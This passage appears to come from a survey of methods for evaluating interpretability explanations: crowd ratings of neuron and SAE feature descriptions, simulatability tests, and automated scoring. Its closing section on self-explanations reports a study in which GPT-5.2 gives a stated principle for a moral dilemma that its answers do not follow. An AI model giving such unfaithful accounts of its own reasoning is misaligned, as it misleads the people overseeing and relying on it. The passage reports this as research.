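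A background in AI also helps because a rater may know how a method has behaved in experiments. Guided Backpropagation maps, for example, barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights, so a rater who knows this has good reason to distrust a crisp map from that method. The rater could not have learned this by looking at the map.

To judge faithfulness directly, a rater has to know what the model does. The workers who divided a sickness score between fever and cough knew this because the researchers had told them the whole rule. Levy and colleagues learned it for one narrow question by deleting the sentences and rerunning the model. Their participants had only the text, and neither a STEM degree nor experience with AI made up for that. Engineers who train a large network have all its weights, but they also have to run experiments to find out which word or pixel changed an output.

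## Crowd ratings of neuron and feature descriptions

A description of a single neuron should be easier to check than most explanations, because a researcher can run any image through the network and record exactly how strongly the neuron responds. Judging whether the image fits a description such as "dog" is harder to automate, so researchers ask lay people. How much their answers reveal about the neuron depends largely on which images they see.

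### What the top images leave out

In the usual task, workers see only the images that activate the neuron most and judge whether a description fits them. Bau and colleagues used this format in 2017 for Network Dissection, which names a neuron by comparing its activity with a hand-labelled image collection. The format is perhaps still the most common way to evaluate neuron descriptions, but *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that it measures only half of what a description should get right.

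Suppose a collection of 10,000 photos includes 200 of dogs and 3,000 of animals of any kind, dogs included. A neuron is active on the dogs and on nothing else, and someone describes it as a neuron for "animal". Every top image shows an animal, so the description gets full marks, yet 2,800 photos of animals leave the neuron silent. Two standard measures separate these facts:

recall = active images that fit the description / all active images

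precision = active images that fit the description / all images that fit the description

Raters who see only active images can provide the first number but not the second.

| Description of the dog neuron | Photos that fit | Recall | Precision | Correlation with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 200 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "animal" | 3,000 | 100% | 7% | .22 |
| "poodle" | 20 | 10% | 100% | .31 |

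"Animal" scores as well as "dog" on recall alone, and "photograph" would too. The correlation in the last column uses all 10,000 photos, so it is 1 only for the right description.

A worker who sees ten images of dogs may well mark "animal" down as too vague, especially if "dog" is another option. That would be right if the neuron responded only to dogs. But a neuron that responds to all animals, and slightly more strongly to dogs, could also have ten dogs as its top images. The worker would again prefer "dog", this time wrongly. Even a careful worker couldn't distinguish the two neurons from these images.

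*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 scoring formulas in two ways. The first test randomly removes half of the images that count as fitting a correct description, which makes the description too narrow. The second adds random images until twice as many count as fitting, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. Recall fell for 99% of neurons in the first test but for none in the second, where it cannot fall because its formula ignores labels on inactive images. Correlation fell for over 99% of neurons in both. Random extra labels are an artificial kind of error, but the results were essentially the same with real broader categories.

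Only five of the formulas passed both tests. Several popular ones failed because most concepts are rare. If a neuron is inactive on 98% of images, a score that credits correct predictions of inactivity as much as correct predictions of activity will be high for almost any description.

### Marking images instead of rating descriptions

Most of the same researchers then ran a crowd study that used correlation as the score. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), Mechanical Turk workers saw 15 images at a time with an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle." They never learned that the words were supposed to describe a neuron. The researchers then compared the workers' answers with the neuron's recorded activity. If aᵢ is the activity on image i and cᵢ is the workers' verdict on whether the concept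 is present, the score is

correlation = average over all images of [(aᵢ − mean of a) / spread of a] · [(cᵢ − mean of c) / spread of c]

where the spread is the standard deviation. Unlike a typical rating, this score depends directly on what the model does. The network supplies a and the workers supply only c, which is a fact about a picture. A description can't earn points for sounding clever, since nobody asks the workers what they think of it.

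The drawback is the cost. One answer about one image costs $0.004, so getting answers from three workers on all 50,000 images would cost about $600 per description. The study covered 1,000 neuron-description pairs.

Showing workers a small random sample doesn't solve the problem. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, 90 random images will contain no example of it about 91% of the time, and without any examples there is no correlation to estimate. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The informative images are those that contribute most to the average in the formula, typically ones that activate the neuron strongly and contain the concept. The researchers didn't yet know which images contained the concept, so they used guesses from SigLIP, a model trained to match images with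 text:

chance of drawing image i ∝ |standardised activity · standardised SigLIP guess| + a small constant

The small constant gives every image some chance of selection. An image 50 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counts one fiftieth as much in the average, so the oversampling doesn't inflate the score. In trials, this method needed about one thirtieth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy. Choosing images by the neuron's activity alone also helped a lot, but less.

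### When most of the "yes" answers are wrong

In a trial with five neurons for clear concepts such as lizards, nine workers labelled each image, and their answers differed from the dataset's labels 13% of the time. Some of the differing answers may have been right, because the dataset names one main object per image and a worker could have noticed another. Even if the true error rate is a little below 13%, it is a serious problem for rare concepts.

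If a concept appears in 1% of images, 100 out of 10,000 images contain it. A worker with a 13% error rate says "yes" to 87 of these, and also to 13% of the other 9,900, which is 1,287 images. So only 87 of the worker's 1,374 "yes" answers are right, or about 6%.

More workers help quickly, as long as their mistakes are independent. By Bayes' rule, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the concept is present by .87/.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number:

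odds after the answers = odds before · (.87 / .13)^(number of "yes" − number of "no")

| Answers | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|
| None yet | 1% |
| One "yes" | 6% |
| Two "yes" | 31% |
| Three "yes" | 75% |

A majority vote would treat all three bottom rows as certain. The real probabilities are likely lower than those in the table, because workers tend to make the same mistakes.

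The calculation needs a starting probability, called a prior. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a uniform prior of 1% for every image and concept, and a prior based on SigLIP's estimate for each image, limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%. With the SigLIP prior, they needed about a fifth as many answers for the same accuracy. The uniform prior did about as well as a simple majority vote, so almost all of the saving came from SigLIP rather than from Bayes' rule.

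Together, the two savings cut the cost by a factor of about 150. The researchers estimate that the whole study would have cost $108,000 with random sampling and simpler ways of combining answers. It cost $720, or 72 cents per description, with two workers on each of 90 images. In the trial, the average error in the correlation with these settings was about 16% with the uniform prior and 12% with the SigLIP prior.

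### Which method won, and who was judging

The study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to estimate which concepts are present in an image, and looks for concepts whose presence predicts the neuron's activity over its whole range. It can combine several concepts but was limited to one in this comparison. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, another model that matches images with text. INVERT chooses from the dataset's class labels. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to write a description based on the top images. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images to test hypotheses.

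The table shows each method's average correlation. The automatic score uses SigLIP's judgments instead of the workers' answers.

| Method | ResNet-50, automatic | ResNet-50, crowd, uniform prior | ResNet-50, crowd, SigLIP prior | ViT, automatic | ViT, crowd, uniform prior | ViT, crowd, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | .241 | .178 | .211 | .297 | .151 | .238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | .190 | .150 | .182 | .185 | .123 | .186 |
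| INVERT | .187 | .126 | .164 | .134 | .077 | .121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | .153 | .158 | .166 | .105 | .067 | .090 |
| MAIA | .140 | .122 | .131 | .150 | .094 | .152 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think it does best because it is meant to cover a neuron's whole range of activity, while some of the other methods use only the top images and produce descriptions that are too specific. This fits the example of the neuron for all animals, whose top images happen to be dogs.

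The same research group built Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, which is a reason for some caution. Such overlap is common in this field and needn't have affected the scores, especially since one of the group's own methods did badly on the ViT. SigLIP's role is a stronger reason for caution. It helped write the winning descriptions, and its automatic scores determined which methods entered the crowd study. It also helped select the images that workers saw and supplied the prior in two of the four crowd columns.

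Choosing the images is probably the least harmful of these roles, because the correction means that SigLIP's errors mainly make the estimate noisier rather than biasing it. The prior matters more because each image had only two workers. If one says "yes" and the other "no", their answers cancel out and SigLIP's estimate stands. Even if both say "yes", a SigLIP estimate of 0.1% rises only to about 4%. The prior therefore favors any method whose descriptions match SigLIP's estimates of what is in a picture, and Linear Explanations chooses its descriptions to match them.

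The columns with the uniform prior are therefore the better test of what people saw. Linear Explanations still leads in both, but by less. On ResNet-50 it is .021 ahead of Describe-and-Dissect, with standard errors of .011 and .013 on the two averages. On the ViT it is .028 ahead of CLIP-Dissect, with standard errors of .018 and .016. Neither lead is convincing by itself if we treat the averages as independent. All the methods described the same neurons, though, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison might be more decisive. Linear Explanations is probably the best of the five, but Oikarinen and colleagues' "clearly the best overall" is a bit strong for the human answers alone.

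They also write that the order of the methods "remained stable" between the automatic and the human evaluation, and take this as a sign that SigLIP's scores are reliable. For the ViT, the order is identical in all three columns. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect is fourth in the automatic evaluation, but third in the crowd evaluation with the SigLIP prior and second with the uniform prior, ahead of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. The gap between second and third place with the uniform prior is well within the margin of error, so the human answers are consistent with the automatic order but don't confirm it very precisely. Agreement between SigLIP's scores and the human scores that use the SigLIP prior is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those human scores already include SigLIP's estimates.

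All the correlations are low. A correlation of .178 means the winning description accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Workers' mistakes and the limit of one concept per description both lower the figure. On the ViT, the automatic score of Linear Explanations rises from .297 to .349 when it can combine concepts, and it uses about two on average. But the correlations are probably low mainly because many neurons don't correspond to anything one can name in a word or two. Ratings of the top images would not have shown this, since a description can fit all of them and still account for little of the neuron's activity.

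Once people have labelled the concepts in an image collection, researchers can reuse the labels for any number of models. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* and so need no new user studies, but they can only test for concepts that someone has labelled.

### Rating features for interpretability

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason short descriptions fit them badly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to avoid this problem by representing a model's activity as a few active features from a very large set, with each feature ideally standing for one thing. To test whether they do, researchers have asked people to rate how interpretable the features are.

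In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared SAE features with neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Raters saw the words that activated a feature or neuron most, the words whose probability changed most when the researchers switched it off, and passages with its activity shaded in blue. They wrote a description of the feature or neuron, then rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Some of the features and neurons were chosen at random. Others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on one of two tasks: making a verb agree with its subject, or identifying someone's profession from a biography.

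| How the researchers chose them | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on telling professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features scored higher than neurons in every row, and features that mattered for a task scored higher than random ones. The score of 81.5 may be partly due to the subject matter, since many of the features that affected the profession task simply detect gendered pronouns or names, which are among the easiest things to recognise.

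*Sparse Feature Circuits* calls the raters crowdworkers, but they came from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. We can therefore learn little about lay people from the results. Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have given more varied ratings.

Raters often made the mistake of describing a feature by the topic of the passages, such as "text about politics", and overlooking a grammatical pattern such as plural nouns. A rater who does this may give the feature a high interpretability score because the passages seem to have an obvious theme. The feature may deserve that score, since "plural nouns" is a clear pattern, even though the rater's description is wrong.

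So a rating of interpretability and a rating of a description answer different questions. Let match(a, t) be how well description t fits the activity a of a feature over all inputs. Then

description t is accurate if match(a, t) is high

the feature is interpretable if match(a, t) is high for at least one description t that people can understand

Interpretability in this sense is a property of the feature, whether or not anybody has found the right description yet. A team comparing how clean the features from different kinds of SAE are needs to know about interpretability, but a high average rating doesn't mean the descriptions attached to the features are true. A description may score badly because the describer did a poor job or because the feature has no simple description.

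The usual rating question is narrower than this definition, because raters see only a selection of the inputs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) asked raters to decide whether there was an explanation of a feature's behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples". The raters wrote down the explanation if they had one and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Five people rated 150 features from one language model and seven rated 192 from another, without knowing which features came from the new Gated SAEs and which from standard ones.

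If "No" counts as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, the Gated features scored .13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to .26 and a p-value of .060. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the new features are "at least comparable", which is fair. Hiding the source of each feature was a strength of the study, since raters could not favour the new method on purpose. But raters judged different features, so we can't tell from their answers whether two people would have agreed about the same one.

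A later comparison of Gated SAEs with two other designs, TopK and JumpReLU, used much the same format. Five raters judged 405 features in random order, and the answers were similar for all three designs. The raters saw examples from the full range of activity and decided whether each feature was mostly about one thing. That is an improvement on looking mainly at the strongest examples, but all the examples still came from inputs on which the feature was active. Raters could therefore notice when a feature responded to something unexpected, but not when it failed to respond to something it should have.

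Small teams of specialists still give such ratings. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a system that interprets both what activates an SAE feature and what the feature does to the output. Two researchers with experience of SAEs independently rated the plausibility of its interpretations of 40 features. They agreed on which ones passed in 92.5% of cases. Their kappa of .83 is far higher than the agreement among the crowdworkers who marked words in film reviews. The system's score also matched each researcher's verdict on at least 37 of the 40 features. This is a very good check on plausibility, but two experts who look at the same selected examples can easily miss the same thing.

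### Features that stay silent

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for a failure that can't be found by examining only the texts that activate a feature. A feature may respond to only a few harmful requests, even if every text that activates it is one. An auditor who labeled it the feature for harmful requests and used it as a detector would miss the rest.

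The researchers gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones, without showing it a description of the feature. They call the share of new texts that activated the feature its sensitivity. This measure is analogous to precision for the dog neuron, but it uses texts that resemble the active examples instead of images that fit a description.

Most of the 1,347 features that an automatic test had scored as highly interpretable did well, but 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of these on a fifth or fewer. These 82 features were unreliable even though they looked clear from their examples. The true share in that SAE could be higher, because the researchers had to leave out features that were very rare or that stopped responding to the original texts once these were shortened. Features in larger SAEs were less sensitive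 on average.

The language model may have written bad imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people several texts that activated a feature, together with one more text, and asked how closely it resembled them. The raters didn't know whether the extra text was another active text, a text written for a different feature, or one of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature. They called 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the active ones, compared with 83% of the extra texts that were active. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated.

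These raters could do their task because it only required comparing texts they could read. The model's activity determined the rest, much as it did when workers looked for ground beetles. The 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* also used a large human study to check a score that measures how limited a feature is to a single concept.

### Asking people to predict the neuron

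A test can also involve the model by having people predict a neuron's activity without a description. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for 767 units (neurons or channels) in nine image models. Mechanical Turk workers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Thirty people judged each unit, and the researchers collected more than 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

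As in other prediction tests, the correct answers come from the network. The test also uses images that the unit hardly responds to, which the usual rating task leaves out.

Workers shown real photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer and larger models were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Workers did worse with feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as strongly as possible. This was true for every model, even though researchers had refined the visualisations over the years to look better.

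The 80% comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were also among the most and least activating in the collection. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme images, starting with ones at about the 99th percentile of activity. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that were easy to predict in the first version were not always easy to predict in the harder one.

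The harder task may be unfair to units that respond to only one kind of object. ImageNet, the collection used in the study, has a thousand classes of roughly equal size. If a unit responds only to lemons, about one image in a thousand will show what it responds to, and an image at the 99th percentile probably won't contain a lemon. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the units' activity tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images, so the weaker images should reflect the same behaviour. This rules out a sharp break between the strongest images and the rest, but activity could also decline smoothly from lemons to things that are merely yellow. Either way, what workers learned from the top images told them little about the rest of the unit's range. The low correlations in the study by Oikarinen and colleagues suggest the same. Testing whether the weaker activity matters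 to the network's output requires an intervention.

The easy version can also reward an idea that is too broad. Someone who decides that the dog neuron responds to animals will answer correctly whenever one image shows a dog and the other a car. A pair showing a dog and a cat would expose the mistake, but images from the two extremes of activity will rarely be that similar. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* classes the task as roughly a measure of AUC, the probability that an active input ranks above an inactive one, and AUC failed the test with extra labels. The method is also expensive, since testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000.

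In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to describe two features of a vision SAE and then predict, on a scale from 0 to 2, how active each would be on new images. Most people named the concepts "branches" and "water", and so did a language model given captions of the images. People's predictions were much less uniform. Their average correlation with the real activity was .51 for branches and .63 for water, and the correlation for water varied widely between people (standard deviation .31). The language model, working from the captions, reached .66 and .88.

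Two features are too few to show how well people predict SAE features in general. But the study shows that people can describe a feature with the same word and still disagree about when it will be active. In 6 of the 20 test images the feature was completely inactive, and only 7 of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of these. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

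## Scoring explanations by whether they help predict the model

To turn people's predictions of a model's output into a score for an explanation, a researcher compares how well they predict with it and without it:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The score needs the second term because people can often guess the output from the input alone. If a sentiment classifier labels 95% of film reviews the way any reader would, readers can predict 95% of its labels by judging the reviews themselves and ignoring the explanation. An accuracy of 95% with an explanation would therefore not show that the explanation helped.

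Studies differ in what the comparison group sees instead of the explanation, and the size of the gain depends a good deal on that choice.

### People as predictors

For *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) collected about 15,000 guesses from crowdworkers. The workers saw film reviews or newsgroup posts with 10 or 20 words highlighted, and guessed which label a small neural network had given each text. Nguyen told them that the network could be wrong, and included many texts it had misclassified. The table shows how often workers correctly guessed the network's label for each method of choosing the highlighted words.

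| Highlighted words | Film reviews (positive or negative) | Newsgroup posts (Christianity or atheism) |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME with 500 altered copies of the text | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME with 5,000 altered copies | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Words whose removal changes the output most | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Words with the largest gradients | 85.1% | 79.0% |

The baseline here is random highlights, which may be worse than no highlights. When the network had correctly labelled a review negative, workers who saw ten random highlights guessed the network's label only 48% of the time, although they would have been right if they had simply judged the review themselves. They probably relied on the highlighted words and skimmed the rest. If so, the explanations' lead of about 30 points over random highlights on film reviews overstates how much they would add to the plain text.

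People scored lower on this test when the explanations were worse. When Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones, accuracy on correctly labelled positive reviews fell steadily, from 94% with no replacements to 74% with eight. Accuracy also fell in Baer and colleagues' experiment when heat maps highlighted the wrong place.

Nguyen then compared the guesses with an automatic measure of faithfulness, the average drop in the network's confidence as the highlighted words are deleted one by one. For film reviews, explanations with larger drops also helped workers more, but the correlations were modest. They were highest, at .29 and .37, for reviews the network misclassified, where workers could not guess its output just by reading the text. For one group of newsgroup posts, the correlation was slightly negative.

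One of these posts clearly came from the atheism newsgroup, but the network confidently assigned it to Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "seminary", "question" and "fill". These words did cause the mistake, since deleting only a few of them changed the label. But they meant little to the workers, who guessed atheism. A faithful explanation can therefore score badly on this test if people can't use it.

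Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with images and 1,150 participants from Mechanical Turk. Each participant studied five images with a classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs on seven new images, and did this three times. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests. Separate groups did the task with and without explanations, so practice could not explain a difference between them. Colin and colleagues divided the two accuracies instead of subtracting them:

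utility = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them

A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. In the first task, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background. The second task used leaves from two families that lay people can't easily tell apart. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had mislabelled.

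| Heat map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Smooth gradient | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Visually striking regions, found without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

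On the wolves and huskies, only the top three methods were significantly better than no explanation. On the leaves, only plain gradients, smooth gradients and integrated gradients were significantly better. No method helped with the foxes. A method's usefulness therefore depends on the task, and a ranking from one task may not hold for another.

Colin and colleagues also evaluated the methods with Deletion, a common faithfulness metric that removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the classifier's score for the class drops. They found no clear link between faithfulness and utility. On the two tasks where explanations helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure.

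They describe this as rather alarming for the field, since researchers use such metrics to decide which methods are improving. But a task with six methods gives only six points to correlate, and Deletion is a disputed measure. In Lu and colleagues' guessing game, a similar test ranked Grad-CAM below random pixels on photographs of food. The lack of correlation could mean that people fail to learn from faithful maps, or that Deletion doesn't measure faithfulness well.

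For the foxes, Colin and colleagues suggest another reason. A heat map shows which parts of an image the classifier used, but not what about those parts mattered. If it highlights the ears, people still don't know whether pointed ears or broad ones count in favour of a red fox. In support of this, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes.

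### Models as predictors

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most studies compare only a few methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replaced each participant with a machine learning model. They trained this stand-in on the material a participant would see, such as a person's records with a SHAP score for each entry, and tested how well it predicted, on new cases, the outputs of the model being explained. When the stand-in predicted clearly better with one type of explanation than with another, people did too.

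The stand-in's accuracy mainly reflects how much useful information the explanation contains. A person may be unable to use a long list of decimals, even if it contains plenty of useful information. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using their method to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

A language model can serve as the predictor without special training, since it can read an explanation in words. *ALMANACS* (2023) is a benchmark that uses a language model this way, with scenarios on twelve safety-relevant topics, such as ethical reasoning. The predictor is tested on inputs that differ systematically from the ones explained. *ALMANACS* compared four kinds of explanation, including integrated gradients and the explained model's own rationalisations. Averaged over all topics, none of them improved predictions over the control without explanations.

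### Predicting a neuron from its description

For neurons, prediction by machine has become the standard way to score descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. It has four steps:

1. Run 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and record how active the neuron is on each token (a word or part of a word).
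2. Show GPT-4 the 20 passages on which the neuron was most active, with the activity marked, and have it write a short description.
3. Give a second copy of GPT-4 the description and other passages without the markings. It predicts the neuron's activity on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. This is the description's score.

In its announcement, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 descriptions, covering about one neuron in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers and in larger models. The low scores may be due as much to the neurons as to GPT-4's descriptions.

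One copy of GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and another used them to make predictions, so the two might in effect share a code. A description could then lead to accurate predictions while meaning something different, or nothing, to a person. To rule this out, Bills and colleagues checked whether people prefer the descriptions that score well. People do prefer them, according to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024).

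This check uses human preference to validate the prediction score, although people usually question whether human preference is itself valid. The check is reasonable for the narrow purpose of detecting a private code, since people are unlikely to prefer gibberish, but it provides less assurance that high-scoring descriptions are true of the neuron. If the people judged descriptions against passages on which the neuron was very active, they would have been as likely as GPT-4 to miss that a description was too broad.

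EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Someone describes it as active on "stop". Suppose the test consists of two four-word passages:

| | please | don't | stop | now | buses | stop | here | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word stop" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

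The correlation is 1 on the first passage alone but falls to .65 over both, so the score depends on how many passages like the second one the test contains. Researchers commonly mix passages on which the neuron is most active with random ones. The most active passages rarely reveal that a description is too broad. Random passages rarely do either, because most of them don't contain "stop" at all.

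*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) confirmed this problem with a stricter test, which treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the descriptions that GPT-4 scored highest had high error rates.

### Picking out the texts that activate a feature

Later methods simplify the prediction. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that a good description of an SAE feature should mainly separate the texts that activate it from those that don't. A feature is active so rarely that how strongly it activates matters less than whether it activates at all.

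In the detection test, a language model reads the description and a set of passages, and picks the passages that should activate the feature. In a second test, called fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the words that activate the feature. Using both tests is informative because a description that names the right word but not the context in which it matters, like "the word stop", can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

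Both tests take fewer resources than predicting activity token by token, so it is more practical to include passages that activate the feature only weakly. Such passages matter because descriptions based only on the strongest examples tended to be concise but too specific to cover the feature's whole range. Descriptions based on examples spread evenly over that range were sometimes too vague to be useful.

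The detection test can penalise descriptions that are too broad because it includes passages that don't activate the feature. But a random sample of such passages will seldom contain "stop". A better test would include passages chosen because they contain the word in other contexts.

*Automating interpretability with agents* provides some evidence that these scores also differ from what human experts consider a good description. The paper used EleutherAI's software to describe features and found that some descriptions were factually wrong and others were correct but unreadable. It then compared these descriptions with ones by human experts who had a full set of tools for inspecting features. The experts' descriptions scored lower than the software's. In 2023, OpenAI had used a different scoring method and found that GPT-4's descriptions scored worse than people's. The experts may have missed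 patterns that the software found, or they may have written for human readers in a way that is harder for a language model to apply.

High scores also need their own baseline. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that had random weights and had learned nothing. Yet an automated pipeline gave features from these networks about the same interpretability scores as features from trained networks.

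A random network turns the same word into the same numbers every time, so an SAE can find a feature in it that responds to "stop", and a description of that feature will predict its activity well. The description is true, but its high score can't be evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned, because a random network hasn't learned anything. To make that claim about a trained network, researchers have to show that its features score higher than a random network's, or that they differ in some other way, such as being more abstract.

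Interpretability scores are also weak evidence of how useful features are for controlling a model. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025) compared SAEs' automated interpretability scores with how well their features steered a language model's output, and found only a weak positive association.

### Explanations that models give of their own answers

Prediction is also one of the few ways to check whether a language model's explanation of its own answer is accurate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In a typical item, a model reads a patient's details, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. Another language model, the predictor, then guesses what that model will say about a second patient who differs in one or two details, once without seeing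 the explanation and once with it.

Mayne and colleagues took these related cases from real datasets, because artificial edits can produce medically absurd patients. They used 7,000 pairs on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors.

If a predictor is already right 90% of the time, an explanation can add at most 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divided the gain by the largest gain possible and called the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

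NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is .10/.30, or 33%. A rise from 90% to 95% gives 50%. An NSG of 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative value means they misled the predictor.

All 18 models had a positive NSG, between 11.0% and 36.5%. In absolute terms, their explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. For one model with an NSG of 35.6%, the researchers put the highest possible NSG at 77.8%.

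Some explanations were much worse than average. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. GPT-5.2 can't have followed its stated principle in both cases, though the principle sounds reasonable. NSG was lowest on these dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on diabetes, at 42.8%.

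Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much as the model's own. They replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had given for the same answer. Average NSGs for the five model families ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% with their own explanations and from 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements.

The models' own explanations were significantly better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations borrowed from other models, which had no access to the one being predicted, gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a sensible account of why any capable model might give that answer. Such an account helps when models weigh the evidence in similar ways, and plausible explanations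 are often faithful for much the same reason. Borrowed explanations are a better baseline than no explanation for testing claims about what a model reveals of its own reasoning.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used both machines and people as predictors. The models answered yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, and the predictors guessed the models' answers to altered versions of those questions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points when the predictor was a weaker language model and by 15 when it was a stronger one. Before seeing explanations, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, which is worse than chance, so these predictors could apparently decline to guess. Some of the weaker predictor's improvement may therefore come from answering more often.

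The 28 human volunteers were hardly better at predicting GPT-4's answers when they had explanations. They predicted 61.4% correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 answers in 700. This could easily be due to chance, or to practice, since everyone made the predictions without explanations first. Yet the volunteers became much more confident, with their average rating rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The paper concludes that explanations consistently improve accuracy for people as well as language models, which is too strong for the human results.

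The volunteers' comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. They helped little when the new question changed a condition they didn't mention. Some explanations misled volunteers. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer used it to predict how GPT-4 would judge police officers. The paper describes such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

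### When the behaviour is unexpected

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found a much less favourable result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They had a language model flag unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, then edit each prompt in various ways and measure how often the behaviour still occurred.

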